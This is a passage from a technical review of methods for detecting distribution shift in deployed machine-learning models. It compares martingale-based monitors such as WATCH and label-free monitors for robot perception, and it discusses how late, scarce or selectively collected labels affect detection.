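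Prinster and colleagues also had to correct their main theorem, which they had stated for any distribution. A later revision gives a counterexample with three observations, in which the gambler expects to gain 8.3% on a bet even though the weights are exactly right. The corrected theorem requires that the order of earlier samples does not affect the next one. They drew their experimental samples at random, which meets this condition. Consecutive weather readings violate it, because the weather in the next hour depends more on the last hour than on the hour before that.

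### A monitor that needs no labels

Hindy and colleagues also run several martingales side by side, but use them to monitor different parts of a robot's software. One monitor checks the camera images and another checks the outputs, such as an aircraft's estimated distance from the centre of the runway. For each monitor, a neural network predicts which of two samples is more recent. If nothing has changed, it can be right only half the time. Each correct prediction multiplies the martingale by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so reaching the threshold of 100 takes at least 13 samples.

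In a flight simulator, the image monitor detected growing camera noise after 15 samples on average, close to this minimum, and the output monitor detected a new airport after 22. Conformal martingales took 38 and 63 samples, respectively. There were no false alarms in 100 trials.

Identifying the cause made the repair much more effective. The next table shows the mean squared error of the position estimates after different responses. The right response was to replace the camera in the first case and to retrain with extra weight on recent data in the second. The wrong response swapped these two repairs.

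| Cause | Before the shift | No response | Retrain on all data equally | Wrong response | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 0.17 | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.17 | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

The diagnosis depends on which monitor responds first, because either shift eventually sets off both. In a separate test with camera noise, the image monitor responded after 16 samples and the output monitor after 26. When brightness changed, a monitor designed for brightness responded first in 89% of trials.

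Hindy and colleagues acknowledge that these causes do not correspond to covariate and concept shift. Neither monitor would respond to a pure concept shift, because the software computes its outputs from the images. The method can identify which part of a system has started to behave differently, whereas WATCH can test whether the old relation between inputs and labels still holds.

### Late, scarce and selected labels

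What each method can do depends on whether labels have arrived:

| Method | Before labels arrive | Once labels arrive |
|---|---|---|
| ODDS | Computes the prior odds for each input | Scores each pair separately |
| Bayesian changepoint detection | Detects input changes, if it has a model of the inputs | Estimates whether and when the rule changed |
| WATCH | Detects input changes and learns weights | Tests whether the old rule still holds |
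| Monitor of Hindy and colleagues | Detects changes in inputs and outputs | Does not use them |

Late labels delay a test of P(Y|X) by as long as they take to arrive. Suppose a hospital model assesses 20 patients a day, each outcome takes 30 days, and the monitor needs 116 outcomes, as WATCH did on the medical data. The alarm then comes about 36 days after a concept shift, when the model has assessed about 700 patients since the shift. Changepoint detection can afterwards estimate when the shift happened, so the hospital knows which assessments to review.

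Late labels can also produce a wrong diagnosis. For the first 30 days after a combined shift, the input-only martingale can grow while the weighted one has received no outcomes from after the change, so the combined shift looks like a benign covariate shift. The two martingales are comparable only if they cover the same patients.

If only a random tenth of the samples are labeled, the test remains valid but needs about ten times as many samples, or 1,160 instead of 116. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) lists several ways to reduce this number, including estimating errors with a second model, combining a few true labels with synthetic ones, and asking experts to label selected samples. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty to test for a rise in the error rate without new labels. Like every test computed from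 inputs alone, this test misses a pure concept shift.

Selecting which samples get labels does not bias the test if the selection depends only on the recorded inputs and the monitor corrects for it. A lender that grants loans only to applicants with high incomes can still check whether the old rule holds for those applicants. However, the error rate on the unfamiliar inputs that Rabanser and colleagues select for labelling is not the error rate of the whole stream.

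Selection is more damaging when it depends on the outcome. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, and users report half of its mistakes but confirm only 5% of its correct answers. Mistakes then make up 34% of the labelled cases, and a monitor calibrated on randomly chosen labels would soon raise an alarm although nothing has changed. Calibrating on labels collected in the same way removes this false alarm. The monitor would still respond if users became more willing to report mistakes, and the labels alone could not show whether the users or the rule had changed.
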